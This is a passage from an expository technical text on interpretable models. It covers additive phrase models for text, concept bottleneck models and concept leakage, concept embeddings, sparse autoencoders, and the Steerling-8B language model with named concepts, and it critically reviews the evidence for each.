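| Aug-GAM | 92.8% | 81.6% | 86.9% | 89.5% |
| BERT reading the whole text | 98.0% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

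Aug-GAM was considerably more accurate than a model with a separate coefficient for each phrase on three of the four datasets. It was still 4 to 6 points less accurate than BERT, which uses the whole text. On financial news, its error rate was 7.2%, compared with 2.0% for BERT. Part of this gap arises because Aug-GAM gives each phrase a fixed contribution. For example, a negation that applies to a word ten places later cannot change that word's contribution.

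The researchers had first fine-tuned BERT on each data set, so an embedding may already contain something like a prediction for its phrase, much as the local networks in the Alzheimer's study predicted disease from one patch. But people can read a phrase, and they can't read a patch of 27,000 points of grey matter in the same way. If "not good" lowers a film's predicted rating, they can see that this makes sense without knowing how BERT produced the embedding.

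A user can also correct the effect of a suspicious phrase by changing its dictionary entry. The other entries stay the same, so someone who removes the effect of "history of asthma" in a medical model would also have to find "asthmatic patient" and similar phrases. The dictionary may be too long to search by eye, with more than 200,000 three-word phrases for the tweets alone. It can sometimes be shortened, since deleting the half of the entries with the smallest coefficients slightly improved accuracy on the tweets and the financial news for models with four-word phrases.

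Singh and colleagues also combined the two kinds of model. Aug-GAM handled the texts it was most confident about, and BERT processed the others in full. When each handled half of the texts, accuracy was on average only about half a percentage point lower than with BERT alone. Users would have exact contributions for the easier half, but not for the texts where they would probably most want an explanation.

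## Do named concepts restore the meaning of the terms?

A modeller can name a learned feature by training the encoder to predict something people have already labelled. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a network to recognise bone spurs, narrowed joints and other signs in knee X-rays. A second, smaller model then graded the patient's arthritis from those predictions alone. If the second model is a GA2M, one of its curves is labelled "bone spur", and a radiologist can say whether it makes sense. But the curve's horizontal axis shows the encoder's prediction, which may also contain information unrelated to bone spurs.

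### Concepts first, then the outcome

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The encoder turns an image into one predicted value for each concept, and the head predicts the outcome from those values. People have to label the concepts in the training images, but not in new ones.

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. Radiologists had graded ten signs of arthritis in each X-ray, and the outcome was the severity of the disease, from 0 to 3. The photographs came with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wings are black, and the outcome was the bird's species, out of 200.

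The researchers trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, the head learns from the concept labels that people assigned, although it will later receive the encoder's predictions. In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the head then learns from its predictions. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising

error in the outcome + λ × error in the concepts

so a small λ lets the encoder sacrifice accurate concepts for a better prediction of the outcome.

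| | Typical error in arthritis grade | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy for the birds but not for the knees, and joint training recovered most of the loss. Koh and colleagues explain that joint training can adjust the concepts to suit the task. The attributes were predicted at least as accurately after this adjustment, but this accuracy measures only whether each prediction falls on the correct side of the yes-or-no threshold.

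Training on the bird labels encouraged the encoder to use evidence other than the named attribute. To remove errors in the labels, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote. If most crows in the data had black wings, every photograph of a crow was labelled "black wings", even if the wings were out of sight. When the wings are hidden, the encoder can predict that label only by recognising the crow in some other way.

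### Additive heads on predicted attributes

The bird model's head was linear, so it was already additive. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* that most concept-based models leave out interactions between concepts. The obvious extension is to use curves for single concepts and surfaces for pairs.

In *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022) tested several such heads on 278 predicted bird attributes, including a neural additive model and their own neural basis head. The neural basis head replaces the additive model's separate networks with a single network that produces 100 basic curves, and each attribute's curve is a weighted sum of these. Every species uses the same curve for "orange legs" but multiplies it by its own weight.

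The same researchers tested polynomial heads in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* (Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan, 2022). For two attributes with values xⱼ and xₖ, the simplest version adds a weight times √(xⱼxₖ). It stores the pair weights in compressed form, so it doesn't need a separate parameter for each pair.

All the heads received the same predicted attributes, so this was sequential training. The second data set below has far more species but no attribute labels, so the researchers reused the attribute predictors they had trained on the first.

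| Accuracy | 200 species | 1,486 species |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 74.5% | 39.3% |
| Neural additive | 76.3% | 41.9% |
| Neural basis | 76.8% | 42.3% |
| Neural basis, with pairs | 77.7% | 46.8% |
| Polynomial, with pairs | 77.9% | 46.1% |
| Unrestricted neural network | 76.8% | 45.8% |
| Unrestricted boosted trees | 71.9% | |

With pairwise interactions, an additive head was at least as accurate as an unrestricted network on the same attributes. But the neural basis head used all 38,503 possible pairs, far too many for anyone to read. Dubey and colleagues found that about 6% of the pairs, still roughly 2,300, were enough for a polynomial head to reach competitive accuracy.

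The improvement from 74.5% to 76.8% when curves replace straight lines is hard to interpret. A true yes-or-no attribute has only two values, and a straight line can pass through any two points, so a curve has no advantage over it. Unless the gain comes from differences in training, it must therefore come from scores between a clear no and a clear yes. This may be harmless, for example if the raw scores needed rescaling to reflect how likely an attribute was. But the intermediate scores may also contain information about the species that is unrelated to the named attribute.

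Dubey and colleagues also tested whether people could follow the explanations. Participants saw eight photographs with the most important terms for each prediction. They then saw only the terms for new photographs and guessed which of two species the model had predicted. With seven terms, they were right 71% of the time for the polynomial head, 67% for the linear head, and 65% for after-the-fact explanations of a neural network. These figures exclude participants who got the first question wrong. Since participants did not see the new photographs, the study shows that they could follow how the model got from attributes to species, but it does not show that a bird with a high value for "orange legs" had orange legs.

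### When 0.6 and 0.9 both mean "present"

Leakage occurs when a concept's predicted value contains information about the outcome that the concept itself does not. Suppose a data set has equal numbers of photographs of species A and species B, which both always have red wings, and the only concept is "wing is red". The encoder returns 0.9 for species A and 0.6 for species B, perhaps because they appear against different backgrounds.

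| | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| True concept | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted value | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Predicted value, rounded | 1 | 1 |
| Score: 40 × predicted value − 30 | +6 | −6 |
| Predicted probability of species A | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The encoder identifies the concept correctly in every photograph. A head that receives the true concept or the rounded prediction does no better than chance, but a head that receives the unrounded value identifies every bird. The plot for the head with the unrounded value shows redder wings making species A more likely, which is false because both species have red wings.

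*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) calls the unrounded probabilities soft labels and the rounded ones hard labels, and attributes leakage to the soft ones. Sequential and joint training let the head learn what the differences between soft labels mean. Independent training doesn't, because the head is trained only on the labels that people assigned. An EBM trained on those labels would have just two bins for each concept, one for no and one for yes, so it would treat 0.6 and 0.9 alike.

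Rounding also discards legitimate information. If a bird's wings are half hidden, 0.6 may be a reasonable estimate of the probability that they are red, and the head should then rely on wing color less than it would at 0.99. A single soft value can reflect both this uncertainty and a clue to the species, and we can't tell from the value alone how much of each it contains.

### The experiments that exposed leakage

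*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used after-the-fact explanations to look for the parts of the input behind each concept, and found nothing that matched the concepts' meaning. Such explanations can be unreliable, so this result alone would be weak evidence. But according to *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021), the same work also found that concept values contained more information than the concepts, and suggested that joint training was responsible.

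Mahinpei and colleagues showed that sequential training has the same problem. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and left equal numbers of odd and even digits. Their two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the true answer to both was always no. They trained the encoder on these concepts without using odd or even labels. A head predicting odd or even from the concepts should then have been right 50% of the time, but it reached 69% accuracy using the encoder's soft values.

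This happens because a soft value reflects how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary between yes and no. Even images that are clearly not a 4 lie at different distances from that boundary, depending on the shape of the digit. In these data, both soft values were strongly correlated with the main direction in which the images differ, and that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

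Another experiment left out a concept that the outcome depended on. Three independent quantities were each positive half of the time, and the outcome was yes if at least two were positive. The encoder had labels for only two of these concepts. With the true values of those two, the best possible AUC is 0.875. The two values determine the outcome if both or neither are positive, but if only one is, the outcome depends on the missing concept. Half of the yes cases and half of the no cases fall into this last group, so a quarter of comparisons between a yes case and a no case are ties, which count as half right. A jointly trained bottleneck with the same two concepts reached an AUC of 0.999, so its values for them must also have carried information about the third. Each of these values predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

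Leakage also distorted the contributions. All three concepts count equally in the true rule, but one looked more important in the trained head. Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding an unlabelled feature for the missing information, but it didn't reliably match the missing concept and sometimes contained information about the labelled ones. Removing the correlations between concepts didn't help either, because uncorrelated values can still depend on each other.

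Even hard labels offer only partial protection. Mahinpei and colleagues made a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no features by dividing images at random, and found that these features captured more about the images than expected. Twenty yes-or-no features can form over a million patterns, enough to encode much more than their names suggest.

Concept labels constrain the encoder to some extent. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, pairing each species with one kind of background in training and a different kind in testing. An ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test photographs, while the bottleneck models misclassified only 48% to 50%. Many species share each attribute, so each attribute appeared against many backgrounds in training, which made the background less useful for predicting it.

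### Measuring leakage and limiting it

High concept accuracy does not rule leakage out, as the red wings example shows. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", which helps it predict that a person is male. To measure leakage, the paper ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the outcome, from weakest to strongest. It then trains one linear classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on their predicted values. If the second classifier is more accurate, the predicted values contain information about the outcome that the true values do not.

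That test may understate the problem for an EBM. A linear classifier can use a difference between 0.6 and 0.9, but unlike an EBM, it can't use a pattern in which middling values mean one thing and high and low values mean another. A modeller who wants an EBM as the head should therefore also run the comparison with EBMs.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) takes an information-theoretic approach, which suits the definition well. One natural measure of this kind is the conditional mutual information between the outcome and the predicted value, given the true concept. This is how much the predicted value reduces uncertainty about the outcome once the concept is known. For the red wings, it is one bit per photograph, because the concept leaves two equally likely species and the predicted value shows which one is correct. It would be zero if the predicted values were perfect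 hard labels.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a visible sign of leakage in a model that learns two yes-or-no concepts and predicts whether at least one is true. When leakage occurs, the predicted values of a concept show more structure than a yes-or-no concept should have. The values for "no" might form two clusters, one for cases where the other concept is true and one for cases where it is false. A histogram of each concept's predicted values is therefore an easy first check.

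Independent training with hard labels is the simplest remedy, and it lost little accuracy in the bird experiment, where sequential training was no more accurate. Its error is higher than the joint model's, but some of the joint model's advantage may come from leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that when soft values predict much better than hard ones, the difference be treated as a sign that the list of concepts is incomplete, and that experts be asked to add or refine concepts.

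The titles of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) and *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) suggest that some researchers don't regard leakage as purely a fault. If labelled concepts cannot fully predict the outcome, only extra information can improve the predictions. But readers of the curves still need to know which terms carry that information. Putting it in a separate term marked "other information from the image" would be more honest than including it in a curve marked "wing is red".

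### What a boosted curve can use, and what it can show

An EBM should be able to exploit leakage that a linear head cannot. Suppose a third species with red wings has a predicted value of 0.75, halfway between the other two. No straight line can give this species a higher score than both of the others, but a curve can, with a cut on each side of 0.75.

Equally filled bins make it easier to separate nearly identical probabilities. If thousands of photographs have values between 0.999 and 1, many bins will lie in that range, and a single cut can separate 0.9991 from 0.9996. A linear head on the same probabilities would need a weight in the thousands to give those two values clearly different outputs.

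On the other hand, the EBM's plot may reveal what it has exploited. Suppose the outcome occurs in 80% of cases with a concept and 20% of cases without it, and the predicted values are accurate probabilities. If v is the predicted value and there is no leakage, then

probability of the outcome = 0.8v + 0.2(1 − v)

This gives 56% at a value of 0.6 and 74% at 0.9. The curve should therefore rise between those values even without leakage, because the concept is more likely to be present at 0.9. The rise should be steady, from −1.39 to +1.39 in log-odds before centring. A clear dip in the middle, or a peak far above that range, would need another explanation. A linear head has only one weight per concept, so its plot is a straight line with or without leakage.

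A jump between 0.999 and 1 is hard to see on a probability axis because the bins there take up only a thousandth of its width. A log-odds axis spreads these values out, placing 0.9991 at 7.0 and 0.9996 at 7.8. But steady leakage may produce no strange shape at all, so a better check is to fit a curve only to cases people have labelled "present". If the labels are right, the true concept is the same in all these cases, so any clear slope must come from something else.

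This argument rests on how the models work, and the bird experiments can't confirm or refute it because Radenovic and colleagues report no EBM results for birds. Their unrestricted boosted trees scored below even the linear head, so boosting isn't guaranteed to find such clues. The trees may have had too few training photographs, at about 30 per species.

### Replacing a predicted concept with its true value

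Named concepts allow a kind of correction that feature 217 does not. If a radiologist sees that the encoder has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur, she can change the predicted value to "absent", and the head recalculates the grade. Researchers call this an intervention. In an EBM, the head then uses a different row of the table for that concept, and of any surface that includes it. Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes a value inside the model. It shows how the prediction depends on the concept, not what would happen to the patient if a surgeon removed the spur.

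In the knee experiment, replacing the encoder's predictions for two of the ten concepts with the radiologists' grades reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model was slightly less accurate than the other two models when it used the encoder's predictions, but it was the most accurate when all ten were replaced, because its head had learned from true values.

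With leakage, a correct intervention can make a prediction worse. In the example with red wings, someone might correct the encoder's value of 0.6 for a bird of species B to the true value of 1. The score then rises from −6 to +10, and the model becomes almost certain that the bird belongs to species A. Koh and colleagues saw a milder version of this. When they jointly trained the knee model with very little weight on the concepts, replacing the predicted concepts with their true values slightly increased the error.

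For the birds, the sequential and joint heads used log-odds, which would be infinite for a certain yes, so the researchers intervened by setting a no to the 5th percentile of the encoder's own values and a yes to the 95th. A joint head that used probabilities responded better to interventions but misclassified 22.4% of the birds, compared with 19.9% for the one that used log-odds. Koh and colleagues suspect that probabilities make training harder. Another possible reason is that log-odds preserve small differences between probabilities near 0 and 1, which leaves more room for leakage.

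The benefit of interventions also depends on the type of head. In the knee models, they helped less with a linear head than with a small neural network, even though the two were similarly accurate before intervention. Koh and colleagues could not explain the difference. A GA2M lies between the two in flexibility, so it would need its own test.

Correcting one concept may reveal that others are wrong too. If the wing is red, it probably isn't black, but an additive head will keep the old contribution for "wing is black" unless someone also changes that value. Koh and colleagues corrected all the colours of a body part together. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reviews automatic solutions, including a network that updates the other concepts after each correction and a model that learns how the concepts vary together.

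### A vector for each concept

Six yes-or-no concepts can distinguish at most 64 groups, so a head that receives only their true values can't tell 256 classes apart. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, faced this problem with photographs of celebrities and responded by giving each concept a vector, or list of numbers. For each image, the encoder calculates one vector for the case that the concept is present and another for the case that it is absent. If p is the predicted probability that it is present, the head receives

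p × (vector for present) + (1 − p) × (vector for absent)

An intervention sets p to 1 or 0, so the head receives one of the two vectors unmixed. During training, the researchers intervened at random on a quarter of the concept values so that the head would learn to respond to interventions.

On the celebrity photographs, this model was about five percentage points more accurate than a network without concepts, and correct interventions improved its accuracy further. But the true concepts alone could not separate the 256 classes, so the vectors must have carried other information.

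Because the head is linear, each concept's total contribution is still exact, but it no longer depends only on whether the concept is present. Both vectors depend on the whole image, so two birds that certainly have white wings can receive contributions of +0.8 and −0.3 from "has white wings". The contribution therefore cannot be read off a single curve, and a reader has to examine the encoder to find out why the two values differ.

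Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues see some of this extra information as a strength. Among birds with white wings, those of the same species had similar vectors. In another test, they trained on only a quarter of the bird attributes, and a linear model then predicted the rest from the vectors with 94.3% accuracy. These results show that the vectors describe the birds well, but also that a vector named after one attribute contains information about the species and probably about other attributes. Someone interpreting that attribute's contribution would want to exclude this information.

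The same disagreement arises over deliberately wrong interventions. The vector model stayed accurate after a few wrong corrections, and its developers recommend it partly for that reason, since people make mistakes. They suggest that the vector for the wrong answer still contains useful information about the outcome. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) argues that a weak response can be a sign that the model bypasses its concepts, because such a model should react less to both right and wrong corrections. It reports that another design, LDCBM, lost more accuracy than the vector model when every concept was wrong. For a doctor who wants to correct the model through its concepts, a strong response to both kinds of correction is the better sign.

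### Asking a language model questions about a text

Koh and colleagues name the need for labelled concepts as a drawback of their method. For text, a modeller can avoid most of the labelling by asking a language model the same questions about every document, such as "Does this patient have a history of asthma?", and using the yes-or-no answers as inputs to an EBM. Each question defines an input, and anyone can check an answer by reading the document. A good answer also reflects the negation in "no history of asthma", which a count of the word "asthma" ignores.

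Wrong answers make the contributions less meaningful, and high overall accuracy can hide a large share of errors among the yes answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have asthma, and the language model answers correctly for 90% of patients with asthma and 90% of those without it. It says yes for 90 patients with asthma and 90 without, so half of the yes answers are wrong. If 4% of patients with asthma and 10% of other patients die, the death rate is 7% among the yes answers and 9.9% among the no answers. The apparent effect of asthma is less than half the real one. A modeller should therefore have people answer each question for a sample of notes, and count the errors separately for yes and no answers.

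Yes-or-no answers limit leakage but don't prevent it. The language model reads the whole note, so it might answer "Is this patient frail?" from a sentence about palliative care rather than from signs of frailty. The frailty term would then partly reflect what the doctors had already concluded about the patient's chances. Questions about facts that the note states directly, such as a diagnosis or a drug, are less prone to this than questions that call for judgement. Asking the language model to quote the sentence behind each answer would give people something to check, although the model may have based its answer on something else.

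## Can features found without labels be read?

Concept labels are expensive, and a list of labelled concepts can leave out something the outcome depends on. Several designs therefore learn their features during training and leave people to name them afterwards. Most of these designs still give an exact contribution for every feature. But people choose each name by looking at what the feature responds to, so the name can be wrong even when the contribution is calculated correctly.

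### Weights that change from case to case

In 2018 David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola proposed self-explaining neural networks. These keep the form of a linear model but let networks compute both the features and their weights:

score(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Here hⱼ(x) is a learned feature and θⱼ(x) is its weight for this input. The products θⱼ(x)hⱼ(x) add up exactly to the score. But two photographs with the same value of a feature can receive different contributions from it, so no single curve can show the contribution for each value.

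Without further restrictions, this form can also represent any model, because the output of an unrestricted network could serve as the weight of a constant feature. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore want the weights to change slowly, so that the model behaves almost linearly among similar inputs. During training, they penalize the difference between the score's actual slope and the slope that the weights imply.

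Suppose the score is x², and the network computes it as a weight of x times a feature x. At x = 3 the contribution is 3 × 3 = 9, which is exact. But a reader who takes the weight of 3 as a slope would expect the score to rise by 0.30 when x increases to 3.1, when it rises by 0.61. The penalty discourages this version, but it allows a feature x² with a constant weight of 1, which moves all the complexity into the feature.

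For this reason, the features themselves should keep the relevant information about the input, be few, overlap little, and be understandable to people. Training can encourage them to keep the relevant information, for example by having a second network reconstruct the input from the features. To understand a feature, a reader looks at the training examples where its value is highest and decides what they have in common.

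A name found this way can easily be wrong. Barbiero and colleagues require a name to apply to the same objects as the feature, so a feature can be called "red wing" only if it is high for red wings and nothing else. Even if the top ten photographs all show red-winged birds, the next ten might show brake lights, and the feature might be low for red wings seen from below. Barbiero and colleagues also treat interpretability as a matter of degree, so the name could work well enough for bird photographs and fail on street scenes.

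### Fewer features in the last layer

The last layer of an ordinary image classifier already adds up weighted features, but there are too many of them to read. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has 2,048 features in its last hidden layer, so recognising 1,000 classes of object takes about two million final weights. In 2021 Eric Wong, Shibani Santurkar and Aleksander Madry kept such networks fixed and fitted a new final layer with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. A stronger penalty leaves fewer features per class but lowers accuracy. A few dozen features per class were enough to stay fairly close to the original accuracy.

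They also tested whether this helped people. Participants saw pictures illustrating some of the features behind a class and had to pick which of several photographs the model would assign most strongly to that class. Participants chose correctly more often with the sparse layer than with the ordinary one. The sparse layers also helped trace misclassifications to particular features and find classes that relied on irrelevant cues.

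This is good evidence that shorter sums are easier to use, but someone can pass such a test by matching pictures without being able to say what a feature means. Sparsity also reduces the number of terms without changing the features, so a feature that responded to both wings and car doors will still do so if it is among the remaining 20. The contributions are exact for the new layer's predictions, but these sometimes differ from the original network's.

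### Rewriting activations with a larger dictionary

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such mixtures. It takes the activations of a trained network, a list of numbers h, and rewrites them using a large learned dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active for any one input:

h = c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + e

The constant is c, each d is a direction, each a measures how active that direction is, and e is the error that the dictionary does not capture. If a linear classifier with weights w takes h as input, its score splits in the same way, and feature i contributes aᵢ(w · dᵢ). Suppose the constant contributes 0.1, two active features contribute +1.4 and −0.3, and the error contributes +0.8. These terms add up to the exact score, 2.0, but 0.8 of it can't be attributed to any feature, and leaving out the error would give 1.2.

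Alternatively, a modeller can discard the original classifier and train a linear model or an EBM on the activities a₁, a₂ and so on. This removes the error term, so the sum is exact for the new model. But as with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, high accuracy shows only that the activations contain the information. The original network may never use it.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) review recent evidence on these dictionaries in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Researchers have found striking features in language models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. But Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders trained from different random starts produce different sets of features. They also found that randomised baselines matched fully trained autoencoders at predicting properties from a few features and at changing a network's behaviour.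 Wu and colleagues (2025) had concluded from a benchmark called AxBench that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders at steering a language model, which means pushing its output towards a chosen topic.

The result with random baselines matters most for additive readouts, because if arbitrary directions support equally accurate predictions, accuracy is no evidence that the trained directions mean anything. Dictionaries also differ between training runs, so names may not carry over to the next dictionary, just as they may not carry over to a new encoder. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which offers an alternative to such methods, so they have a reason to stress the weaknesses. They also warn that a language model can write a fluent label for a group of texts that have nothing in common, so automatically generated names are hard to trust without a separate check.

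### A language model that ends in a sum

Their alternative is to build the dictionary into the network and train both together. Steerling-8B is a language model with about 8 billion parameters. It learns to restore tokens (words or parts of words) hidden from a text. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens that it can fill in any order, whereas most language models write one token after another.

For each position, an ordinary language model calculates a hidden state h and gives every possible token y a score, or logit, of h · W_y, where W_y is a list of weights for that token. Steerling first splits the hidden state into three parts:

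h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

Steerling has 33,732 known concepts, which have names, and 101,196 unknown ones, which training finds without labels. Each concept has a fixed direction and an activation between 0 and 1. A known concept with activation kᵢ and direction Kᵢ therefore contributes kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) to the logit of token y. This is linear in kᵢ, so Steerling has a linear additive model for each of the 100,281 tokens in its vocabulary. In the later stages of training, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active at a position, so each logit is the sum of up to 160 concept terms and the residual.

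The names come from a separate system, Atlas. A language model wrote about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages, and a program grouped similar tags into clusters. The language model then named the clusters it had judged coherent, and merging near-duplicates produced the final list. A smaller network, trained on these results, labelled the whole training text of about 1.5 trillion tokens.

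The training loss adds three terms to the usual error in the restored tokens. One compares the known concepts' activations with the labels. Another trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the known concepts don't capture. The third penalises linear dependence between the known and unknown parts. The program also drops the residual at random, at a rate of 30% in the later stages, to keep the network from relying on it too heavily.

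### What the structure costs

Guide Labs trained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens and then on another 150 billion with more mathematics and code. Madsen and colleagues compare the result with six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation:

| | Average score on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 |
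| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 |

Steerling's score is about 11% below the average of the other six models. After further training to follow instructions, Steerling scored 33.6 on a different set of six benchmarks, 26% below the average of five comparable models. None of these models is near the frontier in 2026. They also differ in data, training and structure, so the table can't isolate how much the concepts lower the score.

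Madsen and colleagues made a better comparison with smaller models, training families with and without the concept module. They conclude that the module causes a small increase in loss that stays fixed as models grow. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a validation loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. But the largest of these experiments used about 1/250 of Steerling's computation, and the estimates are loose. The 90% interval for the loss that would remain with unlimited computation is 0.14 to 2.47 with the module and 1.95 to 2.84 without it. The conclusion is plausible, but these figures don't rule out a larger increase in much bigger models.

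### The sum is exact whatever the concepts mean

The residual is defined as the hidden state minus the two concept parts. Adding the three parts together therefore always gives back the hidden state, whatever the concepts are. In this invented example, the second row uses the same hidden state but replaces the trained concept directions with random ones:

| Directions | Known | Unknown | Residual | Logit |
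|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | +3.0 | +1.5 | +0.5 | 5.0 |
| Random | −2.0 | +1.0 | +6.0 | 5.0 |

Both rows are exact, but a reader might learn something only from the first. Barbiero, who diagrammed the whole architecture in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, therefore calls Steerling a residual model. The same identity complicates editing. If someone changes the activation of a known concept and the software then recalculates the residual, the new residual cancels the edit. The edit has its predicted effect only if the residual keeps its old value.

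Madsen and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their "causal faithfulness" requires the terms to be part of the calculation and to predict the effect of changing them. Their "semantic faithfulness" requires each description to fit its term, and the described terms together to account for enough of the prediction. They note that a concept called "sports" could also carry information about gender. With this kind of leakage, the concept's contribution would still be exact, but its name would not describe everything it carries.

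Even when the concepts are named correctly, a concept's contribution to one token's logit doesn't show whether it makes that token more likely. The probabilities depend on the differences between logits, so a concept that adds 2 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If "hospital" adds 2 to the logit of "doctor" and 3 to that of "nurse", it makes "doctor" less likely relative to "nurse". A reader who wants to know why the model chose one word over another should compare the contributions to both.

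### How much of a prediction has a name?

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each prediction the concepts carry with a figure they call concept contribution. It adds the sizes of the known and unknown contributions, ignoring their signs, and divides by the same sum with the residual included:

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

The average was 0.851 after the first stage of training, 0.876 after the second and 0.893 after the training on instructions. The measure combines named (known) and unnamed (unknown) concepts, so the last figure doesn't mean that people can understand 89% of a prediction. It would be about 0.89 whether known concepts accounted for 9% of the total and unknown ones for 80%, or the reverse. From this figure alone, the average share of known concepts could be anywhere from zero to 89.3%. Using |known| alone as the numerator would give that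 share.

Ignoring the signs can also make the residual look less important than it is. If the known part contributes +10, the unknown part −9 and the residual +1, the concept contribution is 19/20, or 95%. The logit is only 2, so removing the residual would halve it. In a trial with smaller models, Madsen and colleagues left the residual out, which raises the concept contribution to 100% by construction, but this reduced capability enough that they kept the residual.

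The division between named and unnamed concepts is uncertain if the two carry the same information, as with correlated inputs in a GAM. The penalty on dependence is meant to prevent this. The measured dependence fell from 1.907 to 1.546 in the second stage of training but rose to 2.863 after instruction training, when the concept contribution was highest. The penalty detects only linear dependence, the same weakness that Zhang and colleagues found in the penalty on correlated contributions.

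A fixed list of names solves part of the problem of unstable features. If Guide Labs trained Steerling again, known concept 217 would have the same name and the same labelled passages, though its direction and contributions could differ. The 101,196 unknown concepts have no fixed names or labelled passages, so someone would have to name them after each training run, as with a sparse autoencoder's features.

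### Do the names fit?

In the most careful test of the names, Madsen and colleagues took 100 concepts and listed, for each one, words that were unusually common in passages with that concept's label. Nine human annotators saw only these lists and tried to name what the words had in common. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses, a borderline one in 27%, and only noise in 17%.

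Eight annotators then rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts, on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from:

| Name | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Written by the language model | 3.98 |
| Written by another annotator | 3.50 |
| Name of a concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| Name of a nearby concept in the classification | 2.08 |

The language model's names are therefore at least as good as people's. But the study tested whether a name fits the passages that Atlas had labelled. Those labels don't depend on Steerling, so the study can't show that the direction Steerling learned for a concept matches the name.

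Another measure comes closer to that question. For a sample of known concepts, Madsen and colleagues listed the tokens whose logits each concept raises most, and a language model rated how well they matched the concept's name. The average in the final model was 3.81 out of 5, where 3 means that some tokens are relevant but many are off-topic, and 4 means that most are relevant. The same language model had also written the names, and an average can hide concepts that match badly. The measure also covers only a concept's effect on the output, so a concept could score well for favouring medical words and still become active in passages unrelated to medicine.

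It is harder to tell whether the concepts become active in the right places. Madsen and colleagues report an error of 0.002 when comparing predicted concepts with the labels. This is weak evidence that Steerling recognises concepts, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. In a test of the labelling network, a passage had about eight labels. At that rate, a model that gave every concept the same small probability, regardless of the text, would have an error of about 0.0023. The labels are also imprecise. A language model rated their relevance at 2.94 on average, where 2 means weakly present and 3 moderately present, although people gave somewhat higher ratings on comparable samples.

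Steering is a more direct test, because adding a concept's direction to the hidden states should make the text more about that concept. Madsen and colleagues tried this with 72 concepts after the first stage of training. A language model rated how strongly the concept appeared and how good the text was, each from 0 to 2. Steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, while naming the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. For roughly a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, the activation stayed near zero however strongly they steered.

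They then added short phases of training on responding to such pushes, and the scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06. This makes the concepts more useful as controls. It is less clear whether the higher scores show that the names are accurate, since the new training explicitly rewarded the model for producing words associated with each concept. The model can learn to produce text about hospitals when a direction is added, while that direction still contributes to other predictions for reasons that "hospital" doesn't describe.
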